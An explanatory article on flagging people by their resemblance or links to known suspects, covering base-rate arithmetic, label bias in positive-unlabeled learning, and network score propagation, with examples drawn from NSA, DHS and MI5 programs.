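# Similarity-Based Flagging and Guilt by Resemblance in Learned Classifiers

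## Flagging people because they resemble known suspects

Similarity-based flagging means searching a large population for people whose records resemble those of people already under suspicion. Intelligence services, police forces, border agencies and welfare offices use versions of it, and advertisers use the same method to look for customers. In slides dated June 2012 and made public in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked whether, given "a handful of courier selectors", they could find others that "behave similarly". A selector is an identifier such as a phone number, and the couriers were people the agency believed were carrying messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The analysts planned to scan about 55 million selectors seen in Pakistan without tracing any calls outward from the couriers' phones, so they could flag someone who had never spoken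 to a suspect.

### The procedure

Most systems of this kind follow the same steps.

1. An agency chooses a seed list: people it already suspects or has caught, whose records serve as examples.
2. It computes the same features for everyone. A feature is a recorded fact about a person that the model can use, such as the number of trips or shared contacts.
3. It measures how close each person's features lie to those of the seeds, or it trains a model to tell the seeds from other people.
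4. The model gives each person a score, and the agency ranks the population by score.
5. Someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags a person.
6. An official acts on the flag, for example by reading a file, searching a bag or stopping a payment.

Facebook has offered advertisers the same thing under the name Lookalike Audiences. *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019) describes a version in which the advertiser supplies a list of people, picks a country and chooses an audience size between 1% and 10% of its population. Facebook then selects users who share "common qualities" with the people on the list. The advertiser controls how many people are selected but gets no guarantee of how similar they are to those on the list.

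Security agencies may set their thresholds in much the same way. Most data-mining techniques only rank cases, according to the National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), an appendix to a US expert committee's study of counterterrorism and privacy. People then choose the cutoff, presumably based on how many cases they have the resources to examine. *GHOSTMACHINE*, an NSA slide deck on sorting leads published by The Intercept, reports that analysts often had "too many identifiers" left after their first checks and proposes better ranking with adjustable thresholds. Whether a person is flagged may therefore depend as much on how many files the staff can read as on how suspicious the person looks.

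Step 3 contains a choice that is easy to miss. Carvalhaes (2023), in *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation*, describes both ways of doing it for advertising. One can take a person's average similarity to all the seeds. More commonly, one trains a classifier on two groups, the seeds and a comparison group. The comparison group often comes from the unlabeled people, meaning everyone not on the seed list, whether innocent or simply not caught. Let $f(x)$ be how densely the seeds cluster at features $x$, let $g(x)$ be the same for the comparison group, and let $n_1$ and $n_0$ be the sizes of the two groups. The classifier then estimates

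$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{n_1 f(x)}{n_1 f(x) + n_0 g(x)}$$

The score depends on the ratio of $f$ to $g$, so it can be high where seeds are scarce if comparison people are even scarcer there. Suppose couriers make about ten trips a month and other people make two. A simple classifier would then rate someone who makes forty trips above every courier on the list. In that case, the score measures how far a person differs from ordinary people in the same direction as the suspects do.

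To fix this, Carvalhaes replaces the comparison people with artificial points spread evenly over the range of the features, so that the score depends only on the density of the seeds. He tested the method on 70,000 images of handwritten digits, using 250 images of one digit as the seeds. On average, 90% of the 7,000 top-ranked images showed the same digit as the seeds.

Some systems use patterns that people write by hand instead of patterns learned from data. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs one for border control. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) calls it a "decision support tool" that compares travelers and cargo with law enforcement and intelligence data. DHS says the patterns come from officers' experience, trends in suspicious activity, past cases and raw intelligence. Past suspects still influence who gets flagged, but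 through an officer's judgment about what they had in common.

### Resembling a suspect and being linked to one

A person can reach the top of the list by having records similar to a seed's, or by having contact with a seed. In the second, older method, an investigator starts from a named suspect and follows phone calls, payments and shared addresses. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) argues that this method would have been enough to disrupt the attacks of September 11, 2001. US authorities already suspected two of the hijackers and knew they were in the country. The hijackers had lived together, shared post office boxes and booked flights with the same credit cards.

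Following links also limits whose data an intelligence service can examine. As McKendrick (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism*, a service traditionally could get data on a person only if that person had a link to an existing investigation. A search for similar records has no such limit, because it has to process everyone's data before it can single out anyone.

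There is disagreement about how separate the two routes are. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, testimony to a US Senate committee, calls them two ends of a spectrum, and the NSA's practice supports his view. The Intercept published a second SKYNET deck in which analysts first looked for people with certain travel habits, then narrowed the search to those who also showed "unusual behavior". This included both frequent handset swapping and being one or two hops from other suspects, a hop being one step along a chain of contacts. Once an agency records contact with suspects as a feature, the model weighs it like any other, and the final score does not show which route produced it.

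### Conduct evidence and association evidence

Conduct evidence is information about what a person did that bears on the suspected wrong. The National Research Council gives the example of someone who acquires toxins or parts for explosives although their job does not involve them. Association evidence is information about whom a person knows, resembles or lives among. Jonas and Harper describe how Hank Asher, who owned a data company, used such evidence to search its files for possible terrorists in the days after September 11. His criteria included ethnicity and religion. A first pass returned 32,000 people, and he eventually produced a list of 1,200, five of whom had been hijackers.

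Either route can produce evidence of conduct or of association. Two people's records may match because both bought the same chemicals or because both live in the same valley. A phone call to a suspect is evidence of association, while paying a suspect for a weapon is both a link to the suspect and conduct.

Frequent phone changes could be evidence of conduct or only a sign of where someone lives. Swapping handsets to avoid interception is relevant to the suspected wrong, but people also swap them because they share them with relatives, or repair and resell them. If frequent changes are common in the district where most of the known suspects live, a model may give them weight mainly because they identify people from that district. The data entry is the same in each case. Whether it is evidence of conduct depends on why it predicts the label, which can't be determined from the score alone.

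Taipale defends the use of association. He argues that attacks large enough to threaten national security generally need organization, so relationships between people are part of what investigators should look for. Sharing a frequent flyer account may mean nothing, but sharing one with a suspected terrorist is worth checking. This argument is persuasive for conspiracies but less so for wrongs that people commit alone, such as hiding income from a welfare office. It also supports following actual ties to suspects far better than it supports using traits like religion. The National Research Council's committee took no position on whether personal characteristics have predictive value, and added that policy might rule them out even if they do.

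### Concept, label and learned pattern

An agency that builds a flagging model wants to find people who have done some wrong or are planning it. No database records that concept directly, so the agency uses a label it does have, such as whether someone caught, listed or investigated the person. Training produces a pattern, the combination of features that best predicts the label. In the NSA's search for couriers, the concept was carrying messages for al-Qaeda, the label was a phone number the agency had already attributed to a courier, and the pattern was whatever set those phones apart from others in Pakistan. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) draws a similar division, based on work by Friedler and colleagues. In its example of university admissions, success at university is too vague to record, so a model predicts graduation within six years.

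Labels are least reliable as a measure of wrongdoing when the wrongdoing is hidden. As *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) notes, nobody can observe all criminal activity, and some groups run a higher risk of arrest than others. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) cites earlier work showing that a model can predict arrest well and still be inaccurate about offending when the mismatch between the two is non-random. More data of the same kind will not solve this problem. According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024), the true crime rate cannot be observed, so predicting it from arrests requires untestable assumptions. In that paper's experiments, a wrong assumption about how neighborhood policing relates to crime made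 predictions less accurate, and getting that relationship right mattered most for keeping errors even across neighborhoods.

Official action can also change the label. For example, a child welfare investigation may itself help a family. *A Validity Perspective* warns that a model trained on later outcomes, with no correction for that help, will screen out families who would have benefited from an investigation.

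A model can also learn a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but misses what the label should capture. For example, if most of the known suspects used as seeds happen to live in one town, living there predicts the label. The usual test hides some seeds and counts how many the model recovers. It cannot expose this problem, because the hidden seeds mostly live in that town too.

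In airport baggage screening, inspectors can check whether a model's labels and learned pattern match the concept it is meant to detect. They can open a suspicious bag to see whether it holds a weapon, and open a random sample of unsuspicious bags to count the misses. The National Research Council's committee expected learned models to do well at this task. But in 2008 it knew of no dataset that included both terrorists and other people and correctly recorded who was which.

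### Base rates, false alarms and precision

Even a model that has learned the right pattern will mostly flag the wrong people if the base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the target group, is low enough. People easily mistake a low false alarm rate (the share of people outside the group whom the system flags) for high precision (the share of flagged people who belong to the group).

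Take 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are true members, so that the base rate is 0.01%. A model finds half of the members and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 50 members, plus 0.1% of the other 999,900 people, which is about 1,000. Precision is 50 out of 1,050, or about 5%. In symbols, with $b$ for the base rate, $r$ for the share of members found and $a$ for the false alarm rate:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + a(1-b)}$$

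Carvalhaes's results on handwritten digits show how much precision depends on the base rate. One image in ten was the right digit, and his method found 93% of them with a false alarm rate of about 1.1%, which gave a precision of 90%. With the same detection and false alarm rates, a search of the million people, 100 of them members, would flag 93 members and about 11,000 others, and precision would be under 1%.

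Opponents and supporters of such systems draw different conclusions from this arithmetic. Jonas and Harper observe that a search of 300 million Americans with 99% accuracy would name some 3 million innocent people as potential terrorists. They conclude that the method would swamp investigators and divert them from real leads. Taipale accepts that even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false positives when the target is extremely rare, but points to its "lift", the improvement over picking people at random. In the worked example, a flagged person is about 480 times as likely as a random person to be a member, even though about 19 in 20 flags are wrong.

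Taipale adds that real systems screen in stages. Suppose a second check on the 1,050 people flagged by the first keeps 90% of the members and wrongly keeps 5% of the others. That leaves 45 members and about 50 others, so precision is close to 50%. The gain depends on the second check using different information. If it relies on the same travel records as the first, innocent people who were flagged once will tend to be flagged again. Taipale said that staged screening still needed research in real detection systems.

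How much low precision matters also depends on what happens after a flag. Schneier observes in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror* that a false alarm about credit card fraud leads to one phone call to the cardholder. A false alarm about terrorism can lead to surveillance or a search. The European Commission found that automated checks of air passengers in the European Union wrongly identified five of every six people they flagged, according to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by the digital rights group EDRi. These checks may not use a seed list at all. EU law requires a person to review each match individually, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

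### The case for flagging

Investigators cannot look at everyone, so they must choose whom to look at. *Attacks in London and Manchester* (Anderson, 2017) cites figures from MI5, Britain's domestic security service, which was then running over 500 live operations involving around 3,000 people and had previously looked at more than 20,000 others. A ranking that directs attention better than hunches or chance may also spare people from scrutiny. McKendrick argues that accurate prediction could reduce the number of citizens under invasive monitoring, and that this matters more as surveillance becomes cheap enough to apply to anybody.

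Resemblance can also be informative. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) credits automated methods with success against consumer fraud, where examples are plentiful and the systems improve through constant use. It was far more doubtful about terrorism and rejected the automated identification of terrorists even as a goal. Jonas and Harper give the main reason, which is that attacks are few and each is different, so a model has little to learn from. Taipale replies that a model can look for the more common steps that come before an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases. This is a good but limited answer, and it is an argument for using evidence of people's conduct.

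Supporters also stress that a flag can simply start an inquiry. Taipale would let these tools prompt further investigation but never serve as proof of guilt or automatically trigger serious consequences. An MI5 exercise in 2017 came close to showing the value of this approach. It sifted the more than 20,000 closed cases and picked out a small number of people for another look, among them Salman Abedi, according to The Irish Times' *MI5 might have been able to stop Manchester attack, report finds*. But MI5 had scheduled the meeting to reassess him for a date that turned out to be nine days after he killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, The Independent reported. McKendrick describes the method as experimental and algorithmic, though nothing public shows that it scored people by their likeness to a seed list. The exercise also started from people MI5 had already investigated, among whom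 the base rate is presumably far higher than in the general population.

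## What a classifier learns from a list of known suspects

A seed list gives a model examples of suspects but none of people known to be innocent, since some of the unlabeled people may be uncaught members of the target group. Computer scientists call training on such data positive-unlabeled learning. The same problem arises in medicine, where a patient's record lists only the diseases that doctors have found, and the patient may have others.

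Let $y=1$ mean that a person belongs to the target group, let $s=1$ mean that the person is on the seed list, and let $x$ stand for the person's features. The agency wants to know $\Pr(y=1\mid x)$, the chance that someone with features $x$ is a member. Its database holds $x$ and $s$ but not $y$. A model that learns to tell seeds from everyone else therefore estimates $\Pr(s=1\mid x)$, the chance that someone with those features is on the list. This score is useful to the extent that the chance of being on the list rises and falls with the chance of being a member.

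### When the seeds are a random sample of members

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed that the two chances are proportional under two assumptions. One is that everybody on the list is a member. The other is that every member has the same chance $c$ of being on it, whatever their features, which makes the seeds a random sample of members. The proof is short:

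$$
\begin{aligned}
\Pr(s=1\mid x) &= \Pr(y=1 \text{ and } s=1\mid x)\\
&= \Pr(y=1\mid x)\cdot \Pr(s=1\mid y=1,x)\\
&= c\cdot \Pr(y=1\mid x)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line holds because only members are on the list, the second follows from the rule for joint probabilities, and the third uses the assumption of equal chances.

Multiplying every score by the same constant does not change their order, so an agency that only wants a ranked list can train its model as though all unlabeled people were innocent. The ranking will still be right, but the scores will be on the wrong scale. If investigators have found 20% of members, no correct score can exceed 0.2, even for someone who is certainly a member, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag nobody.

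Elkan and Noto also showed how to estimate $c$ by holding back some of the seeds, scoring them, and averaging the scores. In a simulation with 500 members and 1,000 other people, they labeled 20% of the members. The average score of 20 held-back seeds was 0.193, close to the true value of 0.2. Dividing each score by $c$ turns it into a probability of membership, and dividing the share of people on the list by $c$ gives the base rate.

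Random selection may be a reasonable approximation for the two researchers' task, which was to find protein records that belonged in a specialized database. It remains a "standard assumption" in the field, according to *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026). The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) points out that the assumption lets people use ordinary classifiers with only minor changes, which is part of its appeal.

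### When investigators find some members more easily than others

Lists of suspects are rarely random samples. Police find more offenders where they patrol more, and an intelligence service finds more couriers among people whose phones it can intercept. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, replace the constant $c$ with a labeling propensity that can differ from person to person:

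$$e(x) = \Pr(s=1\mid y=1,x)$$

This is the chance that a member with features $x$ is on the seed list. The same derivation now gives

$$\Pr(s=1\mid x) = e(x)\cdot \Pr(y=1\mid x)$$

so the model learns a mixture of who is a member and who gets caught.

US drug arrests are a real example of unequal labeling propensity. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) cites evidence that among people who commit the same drug crimes, police are substantially more likely to arrest those who are black or Hispanic than those who are white. It also cites a study in which police were somewhat more likely to arrest white offenders than black offenders for robbery and assault. The direction of the bias can therefore change with the offense, so a correction that works for one label may make another worse.

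Suppose group A has 10,000 people and group B has 90,000. In each group 1% are members, so there are 100 in A and 900 in B. Investigators know A well and have found 20% of the members in A but only 2% of those in B. The seed list therefore has 20 people from A and 18 from B.

Group A makes up a tenth of all members but more than half of the people on the list. If group is the only feature, the model learns that 20 in 10,000 people in A are on the list (0.2%), against 18 in 90,000 in B (0.02%). It therefore rates people in A as ten times as risky, although the true rates are equal.

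The ranking also directs investigators away from most of the members they have missed. A has 80 uncaught members among its 9,980 unlabeled people, or 0.80%. B has 882 among 89,982, or 0.98%. A random unlabeled person from B is now slightly more likely to be a member than one from A, yet the model ranks everyone in A above everyone in B. If the agency adds the people it catches this way to the seed list, the gap can grow.

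The model ranks people by the product of their labeling propensity and their true risk. A tenfold difference in propensity can therefore reverse the order of two people whose true risks differ by less than tenfold. Bekker and Davis's survey includes a proof that the ranking stays correct if labeling propensity depends only on a person's true chance of membership and rises with it. For example, diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose, so doctors tend to miss the patients whose records look healthiest.

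Something similar would hold for suspects if the most blatant offenders were the easiest to catch and nothing else affected detection. Uneven patrols break that condition, because two people who are equally likely to be members then have different chances of being on the list. Members who hide well also break it. If experienced couriers stay off the phone, most of the couriers on the list will be careless ones, and the model will flag other careless couriers.

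### Why more data cannot settle the question

An analyst who saw only the 20 seeds from A and the 18 from B could not tell that the two groups had equal rates. Each row of this table would produce exactly the same seed counts:

| Possible explanation | Members in A | Share found in A | Members in B | Share found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates of membership | 1% | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Equal rates of detection | 1% | 20% | 0.1% | 20% |
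| Investigators have found everyone | 0.2% | 100% | 0.02% | 100% |
| B has the higher rate | 0.4% | 50% | 2% | 1% |

In these rows, A's true rate ranges from ten times B's to a fifth of it. With a larger population and the same detection practices, we could estimate the listing rates of 0.2% and 0.02% more precisely, but every row would still be consistent with them.

The same is true with any number of features. The data determine the product $e(x)\cdot\Pr(y=1\mid x)$ but not how it splits into its two factors. *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) calls separating them "clearly impossible in general". *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives an extreme case, shown in the table's third row. A model in which investigators have found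 every guilty person, so that the chance of being on the list equals the chance of being guilty, explains the data perfectly.

Weng and Engelhard (2026) point out in *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* that swapping the model of membership with the model of detection leaves the fit unchanged. A program that fits both models to the seed list may therefore produce a good model of police patrols and label it a model of crime.

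Elkan and Noto's estimate of $c$ does not solve this problem. It assumes that the features show with certainty that each held-back seed is a member, but in the two-group example they leave plenty of doubt. The 38 seeds there have an average score of about 0.11%. Using that average as $c$ would imply that about a third of the population are members, when the true figure is 1%.

### Seed lists that include people who are not members

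So far everyone on the seed list has been a member. Real lists also contain people whom investigators suspected wrongly, or who meet a loose definition of the target group without having done what the agency is worried about. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that a non-member with features $x$ is on the list. The formula becomes

$$\Pr(s=1\mid x) = e(x)\cdot\Pr(y=1\mid x) + q(x)\cdot\bigl(1-\Pr(y=1\mid x)\bigr)$$

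If $e$ and $q$ are the same for everybody, mistakes do little harm to the ranking, because the score still rises with the true chance of membership as long as members are more likely to be listed than non-members. The ranking becomes less reliable when some kinds of innocent people are more likely to be listed than others. When the base rate is low, nearly everyone is a non-member, so even a small $q$ can outweigh the rest of the formula.

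Suppose an agency starts with people it has seen carrying messages, then widens the list to anyone in regular contact with them. Groups A and B again each have 1% members, but investigators now find 10% of the members in both, so detection is fair. Many known couriers live among group A, so the wider definition also takes in 0.5% of A's innocent people, such as relatives and shopkeepers, compared with 0.01% of B's. A then contributes 10 members and about 50 innocent people to the list, while B contributes 90 members and about 9 innocent people.

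The listing rates are about 0.60% in A and 0.11% in B, so the model rates people in A as more than five times as risky. Even if B's true rate were twice A's, people in A would still score nearly three times as high. In a sense the model is correct, since it predicts who would meet the loose definition, and people in A meet it more often because of whom they know.

Contamination also makes the base rate harder to recover. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) explains that the data do not generally determine a single base rate, because either group's records could be a mixture that contains the other's. The usual remedy is to pick the base rate that makes members and non-members as different as possible. An agency that does this assumes that suspects differ from ordinary people as sharply as the data allow.

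### What a very small seed list leaves open

A short list can mislead even if it is fair and accurate. Suppose an agency has seven known suspects in a population of one million. All seven live in the same valley, travel every week and changed phones this year. Each trait applies to 1% of the population, independently of the others.

A rule based on any one of the traits flags about 10,000 people and catches all seven seeds, so the three rules are equally good by every measure that uses the seeds. But any two of their lists have only about 100 people in common. A model could combine the traits, but only about one person besides the seeds would have all three. The ranking of everyone else would depend on how much weight the model gave each trait, and the seeds provide no basis for choosing those weights.

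The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. A model that adds up 50 weighted features has 50 weights, and requiring it to give seven seeds the same high score fixes at most seven of them. The unlabeled people's records help somewhat by showing which traits are common and so of little use, but they don't show which rare traits are related to carrying messages. Elkan and Noto needed few seeds in their simulation partly because it had only two features.

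Chance also makes traits look more typical than they are. If 65% of members live in the valley, a random sample of seven members will all come from there about one time in 20. Seven seeds may also carry less information than seven random members. If investigators found six of them through the first one's phone contacts, the habits they share may be typical only of one circle of friends.

### Why hidden seeds do not reveal the bias

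The usual test counts how many hidden seeds a model recovers. It misses biased detection for the same reason it misses shortcuts. If investigators are better at finding members in A, A is overrepresented among the hidden seeds too.

In the original two-group example, a model could flag everyone in A. It would flag 10% of the population and recover about 53% of hidden seeds, more than five times as many as random selection would. But it would be no better than chance at finding members, because A contains 10% of the people and 10% of the members. A model that ignored group would do worse on this test, so the agency would choose the biased model because its bias raises its score.

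*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* describes a simulation of the same effect. One model predicted future arrests from past arrests alone, and a second also used a person's neighborhood. The second model predicted arrests better. In some settings of the simulation, though, it predicted actual crime worse, because it rated people from heavily policed neighborhoods as more likely to offend when they were only more likely to be arrested.

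According to *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, adding a feature can do harm in this way if, after accounting for the other features, its association with the label runs in the opposite direction from its association with the true outcome. If two people each have one past arrest, the one from the more heavily policed neighborhood is more likely to be arrested again but may well have committed fewer crimes, because a crime there is more likely to lead to an arrest. The training data contain only the arrests, so an analyst couldn't tell from them that neighborhood should be left out.

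Testing against unlabeled people introduces a different error, because a flagged person who is not on the list counts as a false alarm even if that person is an uncaught member. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct the usual performance measures if one knows what share of the unlabeled people are members, and extends the correction to contaminated seed lists. But knowing that 1% of the whole population are members would not reveal that the seeds come disproportionately from A. To check that, an agency needs information about how people got onto the list or a new sample collected another way, though *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) also considers statistical tests for random selection.

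### What makes a correction possible

The method can work when the process that finds the seeds does not depend on the features. For example, if a tax office audits returns at random and its auditors recognize evasion equally well in every kind of return, the evaders they catch are a random sample of all evaders. Elkan and Noto's result then applies, and the ranking will be correct apart from the ordinary errors of learning from a finite sample. But at a base rate of 0.01%, an agency that checks people at random must check about 10,000 to find one member.

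A biased list can also work if the agency knows the labeling propensity. Bekker and colleagues reason that a seed with propensity $e$ stands for $1/e$ members, all but one of them missing from the list. In the two-group example, each seed from A counts as 5 members and each seed from B as 50, which gives the correct totals of 100 members in A and 900 in B. For training, they give each seed a weight of $1/e$ as a member and add a copy as a non-member with the negative weight $1-1/e$. On average, this cancels the error of treating uncaught members as innocent.

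Large weights amplify chance variation, though. The number of seeds from B would vary by about four from chance alone, and at 50 members per seed, that changes the estimate by about 200 members. Errors in the propensity also distort the estimate. If the agency believed it had found 4% of B's members when it had found only 2%, it would count 450 members there and rate B as half as risky as A. Bekker and colleagues find that the propensities need to be accurate only for true members, and that underestimating them generally does more damage than overestimating them.

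Most agencies will not know the propensities. They can still rank people within groups if they know which features affect detection and those features are only some of the ones the model uses. Suppose detection depends only on a person's district. Every member in a district then has the same chance of being on the list, so a separate model for each district ranks its residents correctly. To compare people across districts, the agency also has to know what share of members it has found in each.

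Bekker and Davis's 2018 paper describes one way to learn that share. The method requires every district to contain some people whose features make them certain to be members. The share of those people who are on the list then gives the propensity. Their example is a program that looks for commercial web pages, where any page with a "buy" button is certain to qualify. For a hidden group such as couriers, it is hard to think of a feature that would make membership certain.

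Another approach assumes a mathematical form for both factors. Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*, prove that if both are logistic functions, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1, the data determine the two functions but not which one describes detection and which describes membership. To tell them apart, they assume that detection changes more gradually with the features than membership does. Rejchel and colleagues use a similar assumption about the size of the weights. Such an assumption seems reasonable when a person's eyesight or attention limits detection, but less so for policing, where patrols may stop abruptly at a district boundary while crime rates change little across it. In that case the rule would pick the wrong factor, and the pattern of patrols would be reported as the pattern of crime.

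More recent methods bring in other kinds of information:

- **Timing.** Weng and Engelhard study models that use the date at which doctors diagnosed each patient. Someone whom doctors have observed for many years without a diagnosis is more likely to be healthy than someone they have observed for a month. The approach works reliably only if observation lasts long enough for nearly all true cases to come to light, which seems unlikely for people who are trying to stay hidden.
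- **Confidence.** Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, attach to each seed an estimate of how likely someone with those features is to be a member. Dividing the chance of being on the list by this estimate gives the labeling propensity. The estimates can be too high or too low across the board, as long as they put the seeds in the right order.
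- **Thresholds.** Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, avoid estimating propensities altogether. They make a new assumption about how labeling works, one that covers several earlier assumptions as special cases, and report better predictions and shorter running times than existing methods.

Each of these adds an assumption or a fact that is not in the seed list. An agency that wants to use one has to justify that addition separately, because a good fit to the seeds is not evidence for it.

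### How much correction has helped in experiments

Researchers usually test these methods on data whose true labels they know. They hide most of the positive labels in a biased way and check whether a model can recover them. In the table below, F1 combines precision with the share of members found, and a perfect score is 1. AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

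| Experiment | Measure | Assuming random seeds | Correcting for bias | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bekker and Davis, newsgroup posts | F1 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Weng and Engelhard, simulated patients | AUC | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shajarisales and colleagues, animal pictures | Accuracy | 0.896 | 0.904 | 0.960 |
| Kumagai and colleagues, Cifar10 images | AUC | 0.862 | 0.864 | – |

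The newsgroup result is the largest gain among twelve similar tasks. Bekker and Davis trained models to tell posts on one subject from posts on another, and made a post's chance of being labeled depend on whether three words appeared in it. Correcting for this improved F1 in all twelve tasks, by 0.06 to 0.14. Models that estimated the propensities did almost as well as models that used the true values. But the researchers gave the models the three words that mattered, and an agency would have to work out the equivalent for itself.

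In a later test by Bekker and colleagues on eight datasets, correcting for biased seeds almost always worked better than assuming the seeds were a random sample of positives. Methods that made that assumption sometimes did worse than treating all unlabeled examples as negative. They are designed to label the right proportion of examples as positive, but with biased seeds they can reach that proportion by labeling the wrong ones.

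Weng and Engelhard's simulation shows that correcting for uneven diagnosis can make a classifier worse if the modeler doesn't know which features affect diagnosis. They created 4,000 patients with four features, two that determined who had the disease and two that determined how soon doctors diagnosed it. When the model was told which two features affected diagnosis, it reached an AUC of 0.90, as good as a model trained on the true labels. When it allowed all four features to influence diagnosis, AUC fell to 0.57, well below the 0.81 of an ordinary classifier with no correction. The model had often learned the pattern of disease as if it were the pattern of diagnosis. When diagnosis had nothing to do with the features, even the ordinary classifier reached 0.90, as Elkan and Noto's theory predicts.

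In the same simulation, when the patients at highest risk tended to be diagnosed late, the ordinary classifier's AUC dropped to 0.75, while the model built with knowledge of the relevant features stayed at 0.90.

Shajarisales and colleagues used labels from real volunteers, who saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained an animal. The animal pictures that a volunteer recognized became the seeds. For the five volunteers who made the most mistakes, correction improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, perhaps because they still recognized most of the animals, which left little bias to correct. Investigators looking for a secret group probably miss far more of its members, and miss them less evenly.

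Kumagai and colleagues tested their method with only 25 to 100 seeds, closer to the numbers an intelligence service might have. The method raised AUC from 0.801 to 0.864 on the Cifar10 images compared with treating all unlabeled examples as negative, but it made no real difference on records of diabetes patients. It beat a similar method that assumes seeds are chosen at random by at most 0.02 on any of the six main datasets. The researchers produced the confidence values in these tests by training a separate classifier on 10,000 examples whose true labels they knew. An agency that already knew the truth about 10,000 people would have much less need to learn from a list of suspects.

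## How suspicion spreads through contacts in a network

The models described so far score each person's record on its own. Other methods automate the older practice of following links from known suspects. The computer gives each known suspect, or seed, a high score, passes part of it to the seed's contacts, then passes part of that to the contacts' contacts.

### Passing scores along links

The simplest version gives each seed a score of 1 and everyone else 0, then replaces each person's score with the average of their contacts' scores. Suppose a lawyer's four contacts are her husband, a colleague and two clients who are seeds. After one round she scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. An offender with no link to either seed scores 0.

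Repeated averaging would gradually wash out the information about who the seeds were. Label propagation prevents this by mixing the starting scores back in at every round:

$$F = \alpha S F + (1-\alpha)Y$$

Here $F$ is the list of everyone's current scores, and $Y$ is the list of starting scores, 1 for seeds and 0 for others. $S$ is a table of links in which each person's row has 1 divided by their number of contacts for each contact and 0 for everyone else, so $SF$ lists the average score of each person's contacts. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the contacts' scores get compared with the starting score. The computer puts the current $F$ into the right-hand side to get a new one, and repeats this until the scores stop changing.

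With $\alpha = 0.8$, and assuming the lawyer's four contacts have no other contacts, the scores settle at about 0.38 for each seed, 0.22 for the lawyer, and 0.18 each for her husband and colleague. The offender's score stays at 0, so an agency working down this list would reach the lawyer's husband before the offender.

A random walk with restart instead scores each person by the share of time a walker spends at that person. The walker starts at a seed. At each step, it moves to a random contact of the current person with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise jumps back to a random seed. This method is also called personalized PageRank, after the algorithm Google used to rank web pages. In the lawyer's network, again with $\alpha = 0.8$, the walker spends 44% of the time at the lawyer, 19% at each seed, and 9% each at the husband and the colleague. The lawyer now ranks above the suspects because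 every route between her contacts runs through her. Dividing each score by the person's number of contacts restores the earlier order.

Belief propagation treats each person's label as unknown and each link as evidence about it. *Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2018) describes a fast version that uses known innocent people as well as known offenders. Known offenders start with a score of 1, known innocent people with −1 and everyone else with 0. A person's new score is their starting score plus a weighted sum of their contacts' scores. Twenty mildly suspicious contacts therefore raise a person's score more than two would, while contacts known to be innocent lower it.

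This version can also factor in who initiated a link. On a social network, following a fake account makes an account more suspicious, but being followed by one does not. A similar rule for phone records would treat calling a suspect differently from being called by one.

### When linked people are alike

These methods all assume that linked people tend to have the same label. The assumption works well for fake accounts that one operator controls, because the operator uses them together on the same targets. *In a World That Counts* (Li, Martinez and colleagues, 2016) describes a system Google used to find fake engagement on YouTube. It linked accounts that had commented on the same videos at around the same time, and searched for groups around each known abusive account. Manual review found it 98% accurate. Wang and colleagues applied their method to 3.5 million users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese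 social network, and reported that 95% of the 100,000 top-ranked accounts were fake.

The links between YouTube accounts were themselves evidence of conduct, since repeatedly posting comments such as "cool" on the same videos within a short time is what Google wanted to stop. A phone call to a suspect is usually only evidence of association.

The assumption can fail even among online accounts. Wang and colleagues say that existing methods had limited success on networks such as Twitter, where a link implies little trust and many genuine users are connected to fake accounts. Their method keeps adjusting the weights, strengthening a link when the current scores suggest that both ends have the same label and weakening it otherwise. This improved accuracy on several large datasets, but it would help the lawyer only if something else in the data already suggested that she was innocent.

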